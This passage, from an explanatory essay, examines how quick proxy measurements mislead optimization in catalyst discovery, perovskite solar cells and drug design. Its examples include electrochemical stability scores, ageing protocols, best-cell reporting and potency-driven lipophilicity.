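Zhang and colleagues also surveyed 545 published experiments and found that, among the best catalysts, higher activity went with shorter life. To compare the studies, they estimated from each reported run how long the catalyst would take to lose 10% of its activity. The pattern held under three different assumptions about the shape of the decline. It is weaker evidence of a trade-off than it looks, because the best catalysts were those on the Pareto front, meaning that no other catalyst beat them on both activity and lifetime. Such a front slopes downward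 by definition, and would do so even if both values were assigned at random.

The evidence suggests that more active catalysts tend to be less stable, and that this tendency strengthens near the highest activity a given set of ingredients can reach. This fits the mechanism, in which a catalyst's structure affects how much of it dissolves per unit of oxygen produced. It also explains why a search that optimizes only for activity and starts from random mixtures can seem harmless until it reaches the most active candidates.

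### A stability score that improved as the catalyst dissolved

Adding stability to the objective requires a stability measurement quick enough for the optimization loop, and that measurement is also a proxy.

Jenewein, Torresi and colleagues (2023), in *Navigating the unknown with AI*, ran into this problem while searching for a catalyst without precious metals, three years before the Lila search that Jenewein also helped to lead. They mixed oxides of cobalt, manganese, antimony, tin and titanium and tested each sample for about five minutes in nitric acid. They measured the sample's overpotential at 1 milliampere per square centimeter for 20 seconds, ran 120 cycles of one second with the current on and one second off, and then measured the overpotential again. The stability score was the change between the two readings, and a multi-objective Bayesian optimizer was set to lower both this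 score and the initial overpotential. It settled on a manganese-rich region after testing only 6% of the 1,001 possible compositions.

A worn catalyst normally needs more voltage, so a small increase suggests a durable one. But the score falls below zero when a catalyst needs less voltage after the stress than before, and the optimizer treated a negative score as better than no change. Manganese oxides with titanium had negative scores, and adding more titanium made the scores more negative but somewhat reduced initial activity. Several of these oxides were on the Pareto front. An iridium oxide sample that the team made for comparison had a score near zero, which they took as a sign of good stability. The optimizer would have ranked it below the titanium-manganese oxides for stability.

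The team investigated the negative scores because they seemed odd. They measured the overpotential of a film with 70% manganese and 30% titanium at several currents, before and after the stress cycles. The voltage needed for each tenfold increase in current had risen, which suggests that the reaction itself had become less efficient. The improvement probably came from something else, such as a larger surface area.

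They then connected the test cell to a mass spectrometer, which detects dissolved metal as it leaves the film, and repeated a similar protocol up to 19 times over about three hours. At first the overpotential fell, while the film's electrical capacitance, a rough measure of its surface area, rose. Manganese dissolved throughout. Activity, surface area and the manganese lost during steady operation all peaked at around the seventh repetition. Jenewein and colleagues conclude that loosely bound manganese dissolved first and left a rougher surface with more exposed sites. After the fourteenth repetition the activity dropped suddenly, and by about the seventeenth the catalyst had stopped working.

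The screening test had 120 stress cycles, equivalent to one and a half repetitions of the longer protocol's 80-cycle sequence. The whole screen fell within the period when dissolution was making the catalyst look better. The catalyst behaved much like the hypothetical film in the previous section, which seems more active as it crumbles.

It is harder to say how badly the score misled the search, because only this composition went through the mass spectrometer. There is no evidence that it failed sooner than the cobalt-manganese oxide at the other end of the front. Titanium may have helped. Less manganese dissolved during steady operation between the seventh and fourteenth repetitions, which the team attributes to titanium holding the remaining manganese in place, though losses during the stress cycles continued to rise. The experiment does establish that loss of material produced at least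 part of a score that the optimizer counted as exceptional stability.

The optimizer did not create the anomaly, since negative scores already appeared in an ordinary grid of 70 samples that the team had measured beforehand to test the algorithm. Anyone who picked the lowest score from that grid by hand would have made the same mistake. The optimizer reached such compositions faster and concentrated its experiments near them.

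A simple fix, penalizing any change in overpotential, up or down, would correctly give iridium oxide a good score, but it could miss catalysts that are both roughening and losing active material. Roughening lowers the voltage and the loss of material raises it, so the two effects can cancel out and produce the same reading of zero as a catalyst that is not changing.

### Voltage and dissolved metal disagree

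Bai's team directly tested for a correlation between the change in potential during a run and the amount of ruthenium that dissolved, and found none. In longer runs of 20 hours, all eight catalysts that the team followed kept a stable potential, including the rubidium mixture, despite its higher ruthenium loss. Bubbles are part of the reason that potential doesn't track dissolution, and the material supporting the catalyst is another. *Disentangling the Pitfalls of Rotating Disk Electrode-Based OER Stability Assessment* tested the same iridium oxide on glassy carbon, gold and titanium, and found that the time before the sudden voltage jump that usually signals failure depended strongly on the supporting material.

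In the Lila search, Jenewein and colleagues found that after four stress cycles the cobalt film's voltage score had worsened, while the scores of all three palladium films had improved. The direction of the change separated the cobalt family, which failed within hours, from the promising palladium family, but it could not distinguish the palladium film that lasted about a week from the one that lasted six weeks.

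The gain in activity could also have different causes. In palladium oxides, it may come from dissolution that roughens the surface, from atoms rearranging, or from a more active oxide forming. In the indium-manganese film, the team links both the activity and the long life to needle-like structures that grew during operation. This film was the best catalyst in the search, and treating every gain as a warning sign would have counted against it.

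### Counting atoms instead of millivolts

A more direct approach is to count, as Knöppel's team did, the oxygen molecules a catalyst makes for every metal atom it loses. This ratio is called the stability number:

$$S = \frac{n(\mathrm{O_2})}{n(\mathrm{M})}, \qquad n(\mathrm{O_2}) = \frac{I\,t}{4F}$$

Here n(O₂) is the amount of oxygen produced and n(M) the amount of metal dissolved, both in moles. The current I multiplied by the time t is the total charge, F is the charge of a mole of electrons, and 4 is the number of electrons transferred per oxygen molecule. *The stability number as a metric for electrocatalyst stability benchmarking*, which introduced the ratio for iridium oxides, presents it as independent of the amount of catalyst, its surface area and the type of active site. This removes the flaw in the voltage score. A surface that roughens as it dissolves may need less voltage,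 but it makes no extra oxygen at a fixed current, so each additional metal atom it loses lowers S.

We can also convert the ratio into a lifetime. In the device-type cell of Knöppel and colleagues, each square centimeter held about one milligram of iridium and carried 2 amperes. At that current, the cell makes roughly one oxygen molecule per second for every iridium atom, so if the loss stayed constant, S would be about the number of seconds until all the iridium had dissolved. A stability number of 60,000, the value from the flow cell, corresponds to 17 hours. To last 40,000 hours, the catalyst would need a stability number of at least 144 million.

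The rate of loss changes over time, though. In the device-type cell, the stability number rose about a hundredfold between the first hours and the period after the first day. In a simpler cell with acid, it rose only from 70,000 to 200,000. Most of the metal that dissolved from Bai's ruthenium oxides in 20 hours did so in the first 2. The palladium catalysts at the Lila front lost between a quarter and two-fifths of their metal during screening. A film dissolving at that rate would be gone within hours, yet a new film of the indium-manganese oxide ran for more than 1,000. Unless the new film was hundreds of times thicker, the loss must have slowed greatly. A short test therefore mostly measures early loss, and the catalyst that loses the least metal early may not be the one that loses it most slowly later.

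Although the ratio does not depend on the amount of catalyst, it does depend on how the electrode is prepared. Knöppel's team found that the flow-cell value dropped from 60,000 to 8,000 when they used much less of the polymer that binds the catalyst. They suspect that dissolved iridium escaped more easily from the thinner mixture, while a thicker one holds it near the surface and slows further loss.

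Other errors come from how the oxygen and dissolved metal are counted. The formula assumes that all of the current makes oxygen. If some of it corrodes the support instead, the formula overestimates the oxygen and the stability number comes out too high. Dissolved metal can also plate out on steel tubing before it is measured, which makes the catalyst look more stable than it is. Knöppel's team built a cell without exposed steel in the water circuit for this reason.

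For a mixed oxide, researchers also have to choose which metal's loss to use as the measure of stability. Bai's team used ruthenium because it provides most of the catalytic activity. Their best catalyst lost less than 1% of its ruthenium over 20 hours but about 20% of its zinc, and similar catalysts without zirconium lost about half of their zinc. The team considers the zinc loss mostly harmless because the zinc seems to have had its protective effect on the ruthenium by then. In a real device, however, the lost zinc could end up in the membrane, and measuring ruthenium loss would not show whether it had.

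Their measure was also the percentage of ruthenium lost, which is not quite the same as the stability number. Two electrodes that lose the same percentage under the same current have different stability numbers if one started with twice as much ruthenium. The stability number is better for comparing materials, but the percentage is closer to what a buyer wants to know about a given electrode.

Finally, neither figure covers failures in which the metal stays solid, as when the ruthenium oxide film in the Lila search peeled off its support. A detached flake may never dissolve, in which case a measurement of dissolved metal would not include it.

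### Recent searches with and without durability

Activity-only searches are still common. Research POP's *National Taiwan University, UCLA and UNC teams make autonomous catalyst discovery* (2026) reports on a self-driving laboratory that tested about 1,200 recipes for hydrogen evolution catalysts in roughly 3,000 hours. Hydrogen evolution is the reaction at the other electrode of an electrolyzer. Each recipe specified the concentrations of ten elements, plus the voltage and duration of the deposition. About 600 recipes provided the initial data, and five campaigns of 120 experiments followed. The target in all five was the overpotential at 50 milliamperes per square centimeter, corrected for electrical resistance.

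The machine cleaned the electrode after each measurement to prepare for the next recipe, and each recipe took two and a half hours on average, including preparation and cleaning. The loop therefore could not distinguish a deposit that would last an afternoon from one that would last ten years. The team later remade four of the recipes and measured them by hand with a standard method, and one needed 198 millivolts at the target current. This was a useful check that the automated activity readings were sound, but it could not show how long the deposits would last.

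The platform recorded capacitance as well as activity, which helps to show whether a better result comes from a larger surface or a better material. This check revealed that the titanium-manganese film's better result came from a larger surface. But capacitance was not part of the target, and it would not show whether the surface was still changing a week later.

*Autonomous scanning electrochemical cell microscopy enables rapid exploration* (2026) describes another activity-focused system, which maps hydrogen evolution across thin films of gold, iridium and rhodium alloys, and presents it as suitable for many other reactions. The system does not measure stability, which would matter much more if it were used for oxygen evolution in acid, where few materials survive.

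Many laboratories plan to test stability later, on the winners of the activity screen. Zhao (赵, 2026), in *高通量工作流程强化多相催化的过去、现在与未来*, a Chinese news report on a review from Xi'an Jiaotong University, describes how such screening discards more than 95% of catalysts based on short activity tests. The first screen typically takes tens of minutes, while industry needs stability data over tens of hours to a hundred. The review warns that highly active catalysts may then fail quickly, and that screening can also discard materials that only become good at high pressure or after long activation. A later stability test catches the catalysts that fail early, after some wasted work, but it cannot recover good ones that the first screen discarded.

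In *Spatial-adaptive active learning identifies ultra-durable and highly active catalysts*, Cao, Qin and colleagues (2025) used active learning to find catalysts for the oxygen reaction in acid that are durable as well as highly active. In active learning, a model picks the next candidates to evaluate.

Such a search and the 1,200-recipe campaign involved different reactions in different liquids, so comparing them would not show whether targeting durability works better. A fair test would search the same set of recipes twice with the same number of experiments, once for activity and once for durability, and then run the best catalysts from each search until they failed. Bai's activity-guided and stability-guided rounds come closest to this, but the stability-guided round had twice as many experiments and could also draw on all the data from the activity-guided round.

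## Solar cells: initial efficiency, durability and scale

The usual target in solar-cell optimization is power conversion efficiency, the share of the incoming light's power that a cell turns into electricity. If a cell delivers a current density J(V) at voltage V, under light with a power density P, its efficiency is

$$\eta = \frac{\max_V \; V \cdot J(V)}{P}$$

Standard tests use light at 1,000 watts per square meter, roughly full sunlight or "one sun", so a 20% efficient cell delivers 200 watts per square meter. Efficiency, like a catalyst's overpotential, takes minutes to measure on a new sample, but panels in a power plant need to work for 20 to 25 years.

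Much of the automated work concerns halide perovskites, crystals that usually combine lead, halogens such as iodine and bromine, and a positively charged ion that is often organic. A robot can make a perovskite film by dropping a solution onto spinning glass and baking the coated glass. Perovskite cells rival silicon cells in efficiency but tend to decay much faster.

### Fast sweeps and steady output

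To find the maximum in the formula, an instrument sweeps the voltage across the cell while recording the current. In a perovskite, both ions and electrons move, but the ions move much more slowly, and their position affects how well the cell extracts charge. During a fast sweep, the ions stay roughly where they were before it began. The result therefore depends on the speed and direction of the sweep, an effect researchers call hysteresis. In normal use, electronics keep the cell near its point of maximum power, the ions settle, and the cell's steady output can differ from the value measured in the sweep.

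Khenkin, Katz and colleagues (2020), in *Consensus statement for stability assessment and reporting for perovskite photovoltaics*, note that sweeps and continuous tracking generally show similar trends but can disagree, and that hysteresis does not necessarily mean a cell is less stable. A cell's recent history also matters, because some cells improve under light and fall back in the dark, while others do the reverse.

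The discrepancy is small for the best recent cells. The Chinese news report *用一个分子，把全钙钛矿叠层电池推过30%这道坎* (陈, 王 and 梁, 2026) describes a cell with two stacked perovskite layers that reached 31.1% in the team's own laboratory and 30.8% in an outside laboratory's steady-state test. But the discrepancy may vary between recipes, because a recipe can change how easily the ions move. A loop that receives only fast sweeps could then raise its score by finding recipes whose sweeps overstate efficiency more. Tracking each cell for a few minutes would remove much of that risk.

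### How researchers age a cell

The ISOS protocols, named after the International Summit on Organic Photovoltaic Stability, are the field's common ageing tests. Researchers first drew them up for organic cells, and Khenkin's group adapted them to perovskites. They cover storage in the dark, constant light, outdoor exposure, cycles of temperature or light, and applied voltage. The constant-light tests matter most here.

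| Protocol | Temperature | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|
| ISOS-L-1I | Room temperature | Inert gas |
| ISOS-L-1 | Room temperature | Ordinary air |
| ISOS-L-2 | 65 or 85 °C | Ordinary air |
| ISOS-L-3 | 65 or 85 °C | Air at about 50% humidity |

These tests are meant to make results comparable and have no pass mark, but one ageing curve can still yield several lifetimes. Lifetime is usually reported as T80, the time until efficiency drops to 80% of its initial value. Many cells lose efficiency quickly at first and then slowly. Some researchers count from the first measurement, while others restart the clock and reset the 100% mark after the early drop. An optimization loop that maximized the second kind of T80 would not penalize recipes for a large early drop.

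Heat shortens the test but can change the ranking. Tanko, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Stability and reliability of perovskite photovoltaics*, give the standard formula for how much faster a cell decays under harsher conditions:

$$\mathrm{AF} = \frac{I_{\text{acc}}}{I_{\text{ref}}}\,\exp\!\left[\frac{E_a}{k_B}\left(\frac{1}{T_{\text{ref}}}-\frac{1}{T_{\text{acc}}}\right)\right]$$

I is the light intensity and T the absolute temperature, in the accelerated test and under reference conditions. k_B is Boltzmann's constant, and the activation energy E_a measures how strongly heat speeds up the decay. Suppose film A has an activation energy of 0.57 electronvolts and survives 800 hours at 85 °C, while film B has 0.40 and survives 1,600 hours under the same light. Relative to 25 °C, the formula gives a factor of about 41 for A and 14 for B. At 25 °C, A would last about 33,000 hours and B about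 22,000, so choosing the film that lasts longer in the hot test would be wrong for a cool climate. The formula works best when a single decay process dominates. If heat starts a new one, the factor has no clear meaning.

Among the cells that Tanko's group lists, initial efficiency is a poor guide to durability. Under one sun at 85 °C, a cell with an initial efficiency of 25.6% kept 95% of that efficiency after 1,000 hours, a 23.2% cell kept 98.2% after 1,200 hours, and a 21.3% cell kept only 75% after 937 hours. Two other cells, tested outdoors, had the same layers and the same initial efficiency of 16%. One had lost no efficiency after 21,900 hours, while the other kept only a fifth after 2,880 hours. A handful of published cells with different packaging can't establish a trend, but they show that the most efficient cells don't always degrade first.

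Evidence on durability is limited. Tanko and colleagues found no more than eight published studies that tested cells under one-sun illumination at 85 °C, and *Balancing Efficiency, Stability, Scalability, and Sustainability in Hybrid Perovskite Solar Cells* (2026) notes that many groups still use brief or nonstandard tests.

### Predicting 800 hours from 60 seconds

Cakan, Oberholtz and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian optimization and prediction of the durability of triple-halide perovskite thin films*, included durability in the optimization loop. They wanted a perovskite for the top layer of a tandem cell, which sits on silicon and absorbs the more energetic part of sunlight. The search varied the proportions of iodine, bromine and chlorine. A robot made the films, and the team kept them in nitrogen at 85 °C under one sun for 800 hours while a camera photographed them every 20 minutes.

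The durability score was the change in darkness between the first and last pictures of a film. A working film is nearly black, and it turns yellow as it decomposes into lead iodide or rearranges into a crystal form that is useless for solar cells. Bayesian optimization, with 15 initial compositions and 15 chosen by the algorithm, found the same three durable regions as a grid of 80 compositions. They lay near 5%, 11% and 17% bromine, with very little chlorine. A variant with more exploration also found some durable films at 5% chlorine, which the first search missed.

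An 800-hour test is still slow for an experimental loop, so the team tried a faster substitute based on photoluminescence, the light a film gives off after absorbing light. Defects in the film waste absorbed energy as heat, so a film with fewer defects glows more brightly. The robot shone a laser about four times as intense as sunlight on each new film for 60 seconds and recorded how the brightness and color of the glow changed. A random forest, a model that averages the predictions of many decision trees, then predicted the 800-hour score from these readings and the film's composition.

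The team refitted the model 500 times on different random splits of the 80 grid compositions. The most common R², the share of the variation the model explained, was 67.8%, and the best was 80.8%. The typical model's prediction error was about 27% of the average score.

That is a useful result for a one-minute test, but the predictions do not rest on the test alone. Bromine content was the most important input, ahead of the changes in luminescence, and the shift in luminescence color had almost no direct correlation with durability. Running the same model with composition as its only input would show how much the luminescence adds. The fit would also be weaker among the films an optimization loop would select. If predictions and outcomes were jointly normal, an R² of 68% across all films would fall to about 26% among the tenth with the best predictions.

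The score the model predicts is itself a proxy. A film could stay black while its electrical quality declines, and these films had no metal electrodes that could corrode or peel off. Cakan and colleagues describe a stable perovskite as a necessary condition for a stable device and leave finished cells to future work.

The team made finished cells from the initial compositions and measured them when fresh. Film luminescence correlated only weakly with the cells' performance, and the team concludes that the quality of the absorbing film did not limit these cells. Earlier cells from the same robot support this. In *PASCAL* (Cakan, Kumar and colleagues, 2024), about half of a 400-millivolt loss occurred at the contacts, which a test of the film alone can easily miss. Luminescence might become a better proxy once the contacts improve, because the film would then limit performance. The comparison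 would be worth repeating whenever the cell design changes.

### A combined optical score

*Closed-Loop Perovskite Optimization via High-Throughput Optical Proxy Metrics* (Sonneveld, Bloem and Ehrler, 2026) describes a plan to optimize a single proxy for both efficiency and stability. The platform, at the AMOLF research institute in Amsterdam, has already improved film quality by adjusting 20 processing settings over 300 films of one composition. The new proxy will combine maps of luminescence and absorption with measurements of how the luminescence fades after a pulse and how it responds to flickering light. The last two measurements carry information about how charges and ions move, which is largely absent from a simple brightness reading.

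The plan keeps finished devices out of the loop because making and testing them is slow, but how slow depends on the equipment. *Toward Self-Driven Autonomous Material and Device Acceleration Platforms (AMADAP)* (Zhang, Hauch and Brabec, 2024) reports that a line in Erlangen called AMANDA can make and test up to 272 variations a day, or about 1,632 cells, including their electrodes. The line has optimized an organic solar cell, which uses carbon-based molecules instead of a perovskite, over four settings without human intervention. Testing finished cells in the loop includes the effect of the contacts, but a voltage sweep on a new cell still doesn't measure its lifetime.

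To validate the AMOLF score, the team could build some of the films into complete cells, measure their steady output and age them under heat and light. The sample should include recipes that the loop converges on as well as random ones. The team would need to compare the score with efficiency and lifetime separately, since a combined score could predict one well and the other badly.

### The best cell and the typical cell

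The headline efficiency is usually that of the best cell. In *PASCAL*, Cakan and colleagues made five batches of cells with one composition. The best cell reached 17% efficiency, but the median was 15.0%. Some of the scatter in the films had come from uncontrolled solvent vapor, which built up in the sealed chamber when the robot processed different layers at the same time. Under these conditions, the energy of the light the films emitted varied by 3.92%. Processing one layer at a time, with a purge in between, reduced this variation to 0.08%. The finished cells, whose remaining layers the team had added outside the robot, still varied more than the films.

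An optimizer that receives the best result from each recipe tends to favor recipes whose results vary widely. Suppose recipe A gives cells with an average efficiency of 16% and a standard deviation of 0.5 points, while recipe B gives cells with an average of 15% and a standard deviation of 2 points. With six cells per recipe, the best cell averages about 16.6% for A and 17.5% for B. The optimizer would choose B, although a manufacturer would do better with A.

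Wong, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Driven Analysis Yields Insight into the Processing Robustness*, compared two solvent additives for organic solar cells, acetone and 1-chloronaphthalene, across 57 and 64 processing conditions respectively, with 12 to 18 cells per condition. The best single cell contained 1-chloronaphthalene, but cells with acetone had a higher average efficiency, 9.1% compared with 6.7%.

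The team then used a model to estimate how much of the range of conditions would give cells above 9% efficiency. The share was about 73% for acetone and less than a fifth for 1-chloronaphthalene, so small drifts in humidity or drying speed would do less harm to a process with acetone. These percentages depend on how wide a range the researchers consider, and the 1-chloronaphthalene model fit poorly, with an R² of 0.31. The measured averages do not depend on the model. High-boiling additives such as 1-chloronaphthalene can also stay in the film and shorten its life, so choosing an additive by its best cell might lead to a process that is more sensitive to drift and cells that fail sooner.

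Wong's experiments followed a fixed plan, but a closed loop could use the same idea by scoring each recipe on its median cell or on how well similar recipes perform. *Hybrid Learning Enables Reproducible >24% Efficiency in Autonomously Fabricated Perovskites Solar Cells* (Wang, Perea-Puente and colleagues, 2025) made reproducibility an explicit aim of its autonomous framework. *Autonomous Optimization of Air-Processed Perovskite Solar Cell in a Multidimensional Parameter Space* (Zhang, Le Corre and colleagues, 2025) reports five recipes with efficiencies above 23%, the highest at 23.7%. With five recipes that close, a team could choose the one that ages best or varies least, even if its efficiency is a fraction of a point lower.

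### From a small cell to a panel

Record efficiencies come from very small cells. In *一瓶变色溶液引出的“科学”突破*, 朱 and 李 (2026) report that a cell of 0.06 square centimeters made with a new additive reached 27.7% efficiency, with a certified steady-state value of 27.4%. A panel measuring one meter by two meters, made on a trial production line, reached 20.1%. Large panels lose some efficiency for ordinary reasons, such as the resistance of the transparent electrode and the area taken up by connections between cells.

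The team behind the additive also found a chemical reason. Acid from a layer under the perovskite reacts with the solvent while the film is still wet and causes iodine to oxidize, which leaves defects. A larger film takes longer to dry, so more defects can form. This resembles the change in regime that Manheim and Garrabrant describe, because a process that hardly matters in a small cell can dominate in a panel. A loop that optimized small cells could settle on a slow-drying recipe with no sign of the problem in its measurements.

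Every recipe might lose the same share of its efficiency when scaled up, so the drop from 27.7% to 20.1% does not show that small cells rank recipes wrongly. Testing this would require panels from several recipes, including some that performed worse as small cells. Size seems to matter less among industrial panels. Tanko and colleagues report efficiencies of 19% to 21.5% for single-layer perovskite modules from 800 to 20,000 square centimeters.

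### A loop whose cells lasted

*Autonomous closed-loop framework for reproducible perovskite solar cells* (Gao, Lu and colleagues, 2026), published in Nature, is the best evidence against expecting trouble from searches that optimize for efficiency. The team used machine learning and quantum calculations to choose a passivation molecule, which binds to defects in the perovskite and makes them harmless. An automated platform then refined the manufacturing process with Bayesian optimization and symbolic regression, a method that searches for simple formulas that fit the data.

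The resulting 0.05-square-centimeter cells reached 27.22% efficiency, and a certified test with power tracking gave 27.18%, so the sweep had overstated their efficiency only slightly. Small modules of 21.4 square centimeters reached 23.49%. The devices kept 98.7% of their initial efficiency after 1,200 hours of operation, and efficiency was almost five times as reproducible as with manual fabrication. The gaps between fresh and aged cells, best and typical cells, and cells and modules were all fairly small.

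How to interpret this result depends on what the loop was optimizing. The study's abstract describes the loop's task as refining the fabrication process, and the abstract of a related talk, *Autonomous Closed-Loop Discovery and Reproducible Manufacturing for High-Performance Perovskite Solar Cells*, mentions processing conditions and device performance. Neither specifies whether lifetime or module efficiency was part of the target or was only checked later. If the loop optimized only the efficiency of small cells, then optimizing that proxy also gave good lifetime and module efficiency. If lifetime was part of the target, the study shows that a broader objective need not reduce efficiency much.

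The ageing test was also mild. It followed ISOS-L-1I, with constant light and no added heat or moisture. At a site that receives the equivalent of 1,500 hours of full sun a year, 1,200 hours is less than ten months of sunlight. Cakan and colleagues cite a device that decayed about 40 times faster in a hot test than at 25 °C. If that factor applied here, 30 hours of hot testing would have been equivalent to the full 1,200-hour test.

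Other searches have found cells that last under harsher conditions. Zhang, Hauch and Brabec describe a robotic screen of 160 perovskites for stability under light and heat. A cell with the best composition still had 99% of its peak efficiency after 1,450 hours. The cell also had a new two-layer polymer contact, so its durability cannot be attributed to the composition alone. The 99% figure also leaves out any change in efficiency before the peak.

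Defects may explain why efficiency and lifetime can improve together more easily in perovskites than activity and stability do in oxygen catalysts. Defects waste charge, which lowers efficiency, and they can also help ions move and decay begin, so a molecule that repairs them can improve both efficiency and lifetime. Efficiency would then be a fairly good proxy for lifetime while a search is still removing defects, and a worse one when the remaining gains come from elsewhere, such as an additive that improves the film but stays in it. Ageing some of the loop's less efficient cells alongside its most efficient ones would show which case applies.

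## Potency and molecular obesity in drug design

In drug design, the quick measurement is potency: how little of a compound it takes to act on its target, usually a protein involved in a disease. Chemists often report potency as an IC50, the concentration that halves the protein's activity, and convert it to a logarithm:

$$\mathrm{pIC}_{50} = -\log_{10}\left(\mathrm{IC}_{50}\ \text{in moles per liter}\right)$$

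An IC50 of 100 nanomolar gives a pIC50 of 7, and a compound ten times as potent has a pIC50 of 8. The true objective is a medicine that reaches its target protein in a patient's body, acts for long enough and is safe. Clinical trials take years, so only a few of a project's compounds enter one.

Before clinical trials, drug projects run in design–make–test cycles. A project usually starts from a hit, a compound that showed some activity when robots screened a large collection. Chemists design variants of the hit, synthesize and measure them, and base the next round on the best ones. When a compound looks good enough for detailed work, they call it a lead. A self-driving laboratory runs the same cycle, but in most drug projects people choose and make the molecules.

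Lipophilicity, a compound's preference for fat over water, tends to change along the way. Chemists usually measure it by logP, the base-10 logarithm of the ratio of a compound's concentration in octanol, an oily alcohol, to its concentration in water. A compound with a logP of 3, which chemists would call greasy, is a thousand times as concentrated in octanol as in water.

### Why potent compounds get greasy

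Before a compound binds, water surrounds it and fills the protein's binding pocket. Binding pushes much of this water out. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe explains that a compound has to interact more favorably with the protein than with water, and that the easy way to achieve this is to make the compound hydrophobic.

The strength of binding depends on the change in free energy:

$$\Delta G = \Delta H - T\Delta S = RT \ln K_d$$

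K_d is the dissociation constant (lower means tighter binding), R is the gas constant, and T is the temperature. A chemist can improve the enthalpy, ΔH, by adding an attraction such as a hydrogen bond, or the entropy, ΔS, largely by freeing more water. Keserű explains in *Thermodynamics guided lead discovery and optimization* why improving the entropy is easier. A hydrogen bond helps only if the atoms line up well. Binding must also strip away water held by the added polar atom, and the new bond makes the compound and protein less flexible, so the gain can be canceled. A greasy group gives up its water readily, and little offsets the benefit.

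In a batch of new variants, the greasy ones are more likely to improve potency. If the chemists keep the most potent compound and repeat, the compounds get greasier over the rounds. They also get larger, because more atoms can make more contacts with the protein. Adding a greasy group is like depositing a thicker catalyst film, since both improve the measurement without improving what it was meant to indicate.

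*Molecular obesity, potency and other addictions in drug discovery* (Hann, 2011) adds several reasons that come from how projects run. Potency is easy to measure once the assay works, so its results often come back first, and teams design the next compounds before seeing the rest of the data. Chemists are also trained to build molecules up, and seldom to take them apart. After the first assay on an isolated protein, compounds usually have to work in living cells, and lipophilicity helps them cross the cell membrane. A study of 9,598 AstraZeneca compounds found that larger molecules need more lipophilicity to do this.

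Lowe also describes a problem with dividing the work. A team may assign each region of the molecule to a different chemist, who adds a little weight to gain a little potency, and the assembled compound then carries all the added weight. Once a very potent compound exists, managers want to know why nobody is developing it.

### Hann's case against potency

Hann introduced the term "molecular obesity" for potency gained through excess size and lipophilicity, and argued that it makes drug candidates fail later in development. Greasy compounds dissolve poorly in water. Special formulations can still get them into the body, but Hann suspects this only delays the failure until a later, more expensive stage. Between 1991 and 2000, poor absorption and distribution became a much less common reason for dropping candidates, while toxicity became a more common one.

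The body normally gets rid of greasy foreign compounds by converting them into more water-soluble ones. To make a drug last longer, chemists block the sites where this happens, and the body may then use other reactions that make more toxic products. Greasy compounds also tend to be less selective, because a greasy group can stick to many proteins, whereas a hydrogen bond works only in certain directions. Each extra unit of logP also puts about ten times as much compound in the cell membranes, where many signaling proteins sit, so even weak binding to the wrong protein can have an effect.

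Hann cites a study of 245 compounds in which those with a logP below 3 and a polar surface above 75 square ångströms had toxicity odds of 0.39. Compounds with a higher logP and a smaller polar surface had odds of 2.4, about six times as high. But among the compounds with the larger polar surface, logP made almost no difference, with odds of 0.39 below a logP of 3 and 0.41 above it. These figures use the total concentration of drug in the blood. With the unbound drug alone, the corresponding odds were 0.38 and 0.81. Lipophilicity seems to raise toxicity mainly in molecules with little polar surface.

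Hann also questions how much potency a drug needs. Projects often aim for a pIC50 of 9 or more, but the median for existing drugs is about 7.7, which is twenty times less potent. A more potent drug should work at a lower dose, which is one reason to aim higher. Leeson, Bento and colleagues (2021), in *Target-based evaluation of 'drug-like' properties and ligand efficiencies*, tested this on 562 oral drugs and found a correlation of −0.39 between potency and maximum daily dose, compared with −0.51 in an earlier analysis of 261 drugs. Potency therefore accounts for 15% to 26% of the variation in dose.

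The link may be stronger among compounds in general, because marketed drugs have already been selected for potency, which weakens any correlation among them. Still, the trend over time supports Hann's argument. Among the drugs with the highest doses, median potency rose about fiftyfold between those approved before 1990 and those approved from 2010 to 2020, yet the newer drugs still needed high doses. They were also larger and greasier. Leeson and colleagues suggest that the higher potency no longer makes up for the resulting problems with absorption and metabolism.

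Hann concedes that nobody can tell how many better, less potent drugs the industry has missed. Trials are too expensive to include compounds that failed the potency requirement, so there are no trial results for them to compare with those of the more potent compounds.

### Changes from hit to lead

*The influence of lead discovery strategies on the properties of drug candidates* (Keserű and Makara, 2009) attributes the poor properties of recent leads to high-throughput screening and the usual ways of improving hits. It compares 335 pairs of hits and leads from high-throughput screening with 84 pairs from other methods. Keserű later compared some of the average changes with figures for other kinds of project.

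| Kind of project | Potency, log units | Weight, daltons | logP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening hit to lead | +1.39 | +51.5 | +0.27 |
| Optimization of a fragment | +2.71 | +185.1 | +1.3 |
| Successful optimization of a lead | +2.08 | +89.9 | +0.05 |

A fragment is a very small starting compound, usually under 300 daltons (a dalton is roughly the mass of a hydrogen atom). Screening hits show a seemingly modest increase in logP, but much of the grease in these projects came from the choice of hit. According to *LELP fragments reach their potential* (2009), on the drug-design blog Practical Fragments, these hits were already greasier than hits from any other method, and their average properties were worse than those of 541 approved drugs.

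Fragments began with the lowest lipophilicity but lost most of that advantage as chemists enlarged them, and the resulting leads resembled those from screening. The post gives two possible reasons. Companies often try fragments only after screening has failed, which leaves them with the harder targets. Teams also get credit for the number of compounds they pass on to the next stage, which encourages simple chemistry that raises lipophilicity quickly.

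In successful lead optimization, potency rose more than a hundredfold with almost no change in logP. Successful fragment projects also added less lipophilicity than fragment projects overall, about 0.7 units of logP for a potency gain of 3.05. Potency can therefore increase with little added lipophilicity. These averages do not establish that limiting lipophilicity caused the success, because an easier target could have made both possible.

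Leeson and colleagues provide the strongest evidence against a simple version of Hann's argument. They compared 643 drugs with published compounds that act on the same proteins. The 141 drugs approved from 2010 to 2020 were neither lighter nor less greasy than their competitors, and were best distinguished by their higher potency. All but 9 were more potent than the typical competitor.

Part of this is unavoidable, since teams that insist on potency will produce potent drugs whether or not patients benefit from it. The comparison is also weak evidence about whether drugs in general have become too heavy, because the competitors have become heavier too. But it undermines the idea that a successful drug has to be leaner than the alternatives for its target. Leeson and colleagues attribute much of the increase in size to the choice of targets, some of which have binding sites that need large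 molecules. Keserű instead points to differences in company culture and strategy. Both could be true, and the pressure to increase lipophilicity is probably strongest in projects on difficult targets.

### Potency per atom and potency minus grease

Medicinal chemists have tried to repair potency by correcting it for size or lipophilicity. The two most common corrections are ligand efficiency (LE) and lipophilic ligand efficiency (LLE), also called lipophilic efficiency:

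$$\mathrm{LE} = \frac{1.37 \times \mathrm{pIC}_{50}}{N}, \qquad \mathrm{LLE} = \mathrm{pIC}_{50} - \log P$$

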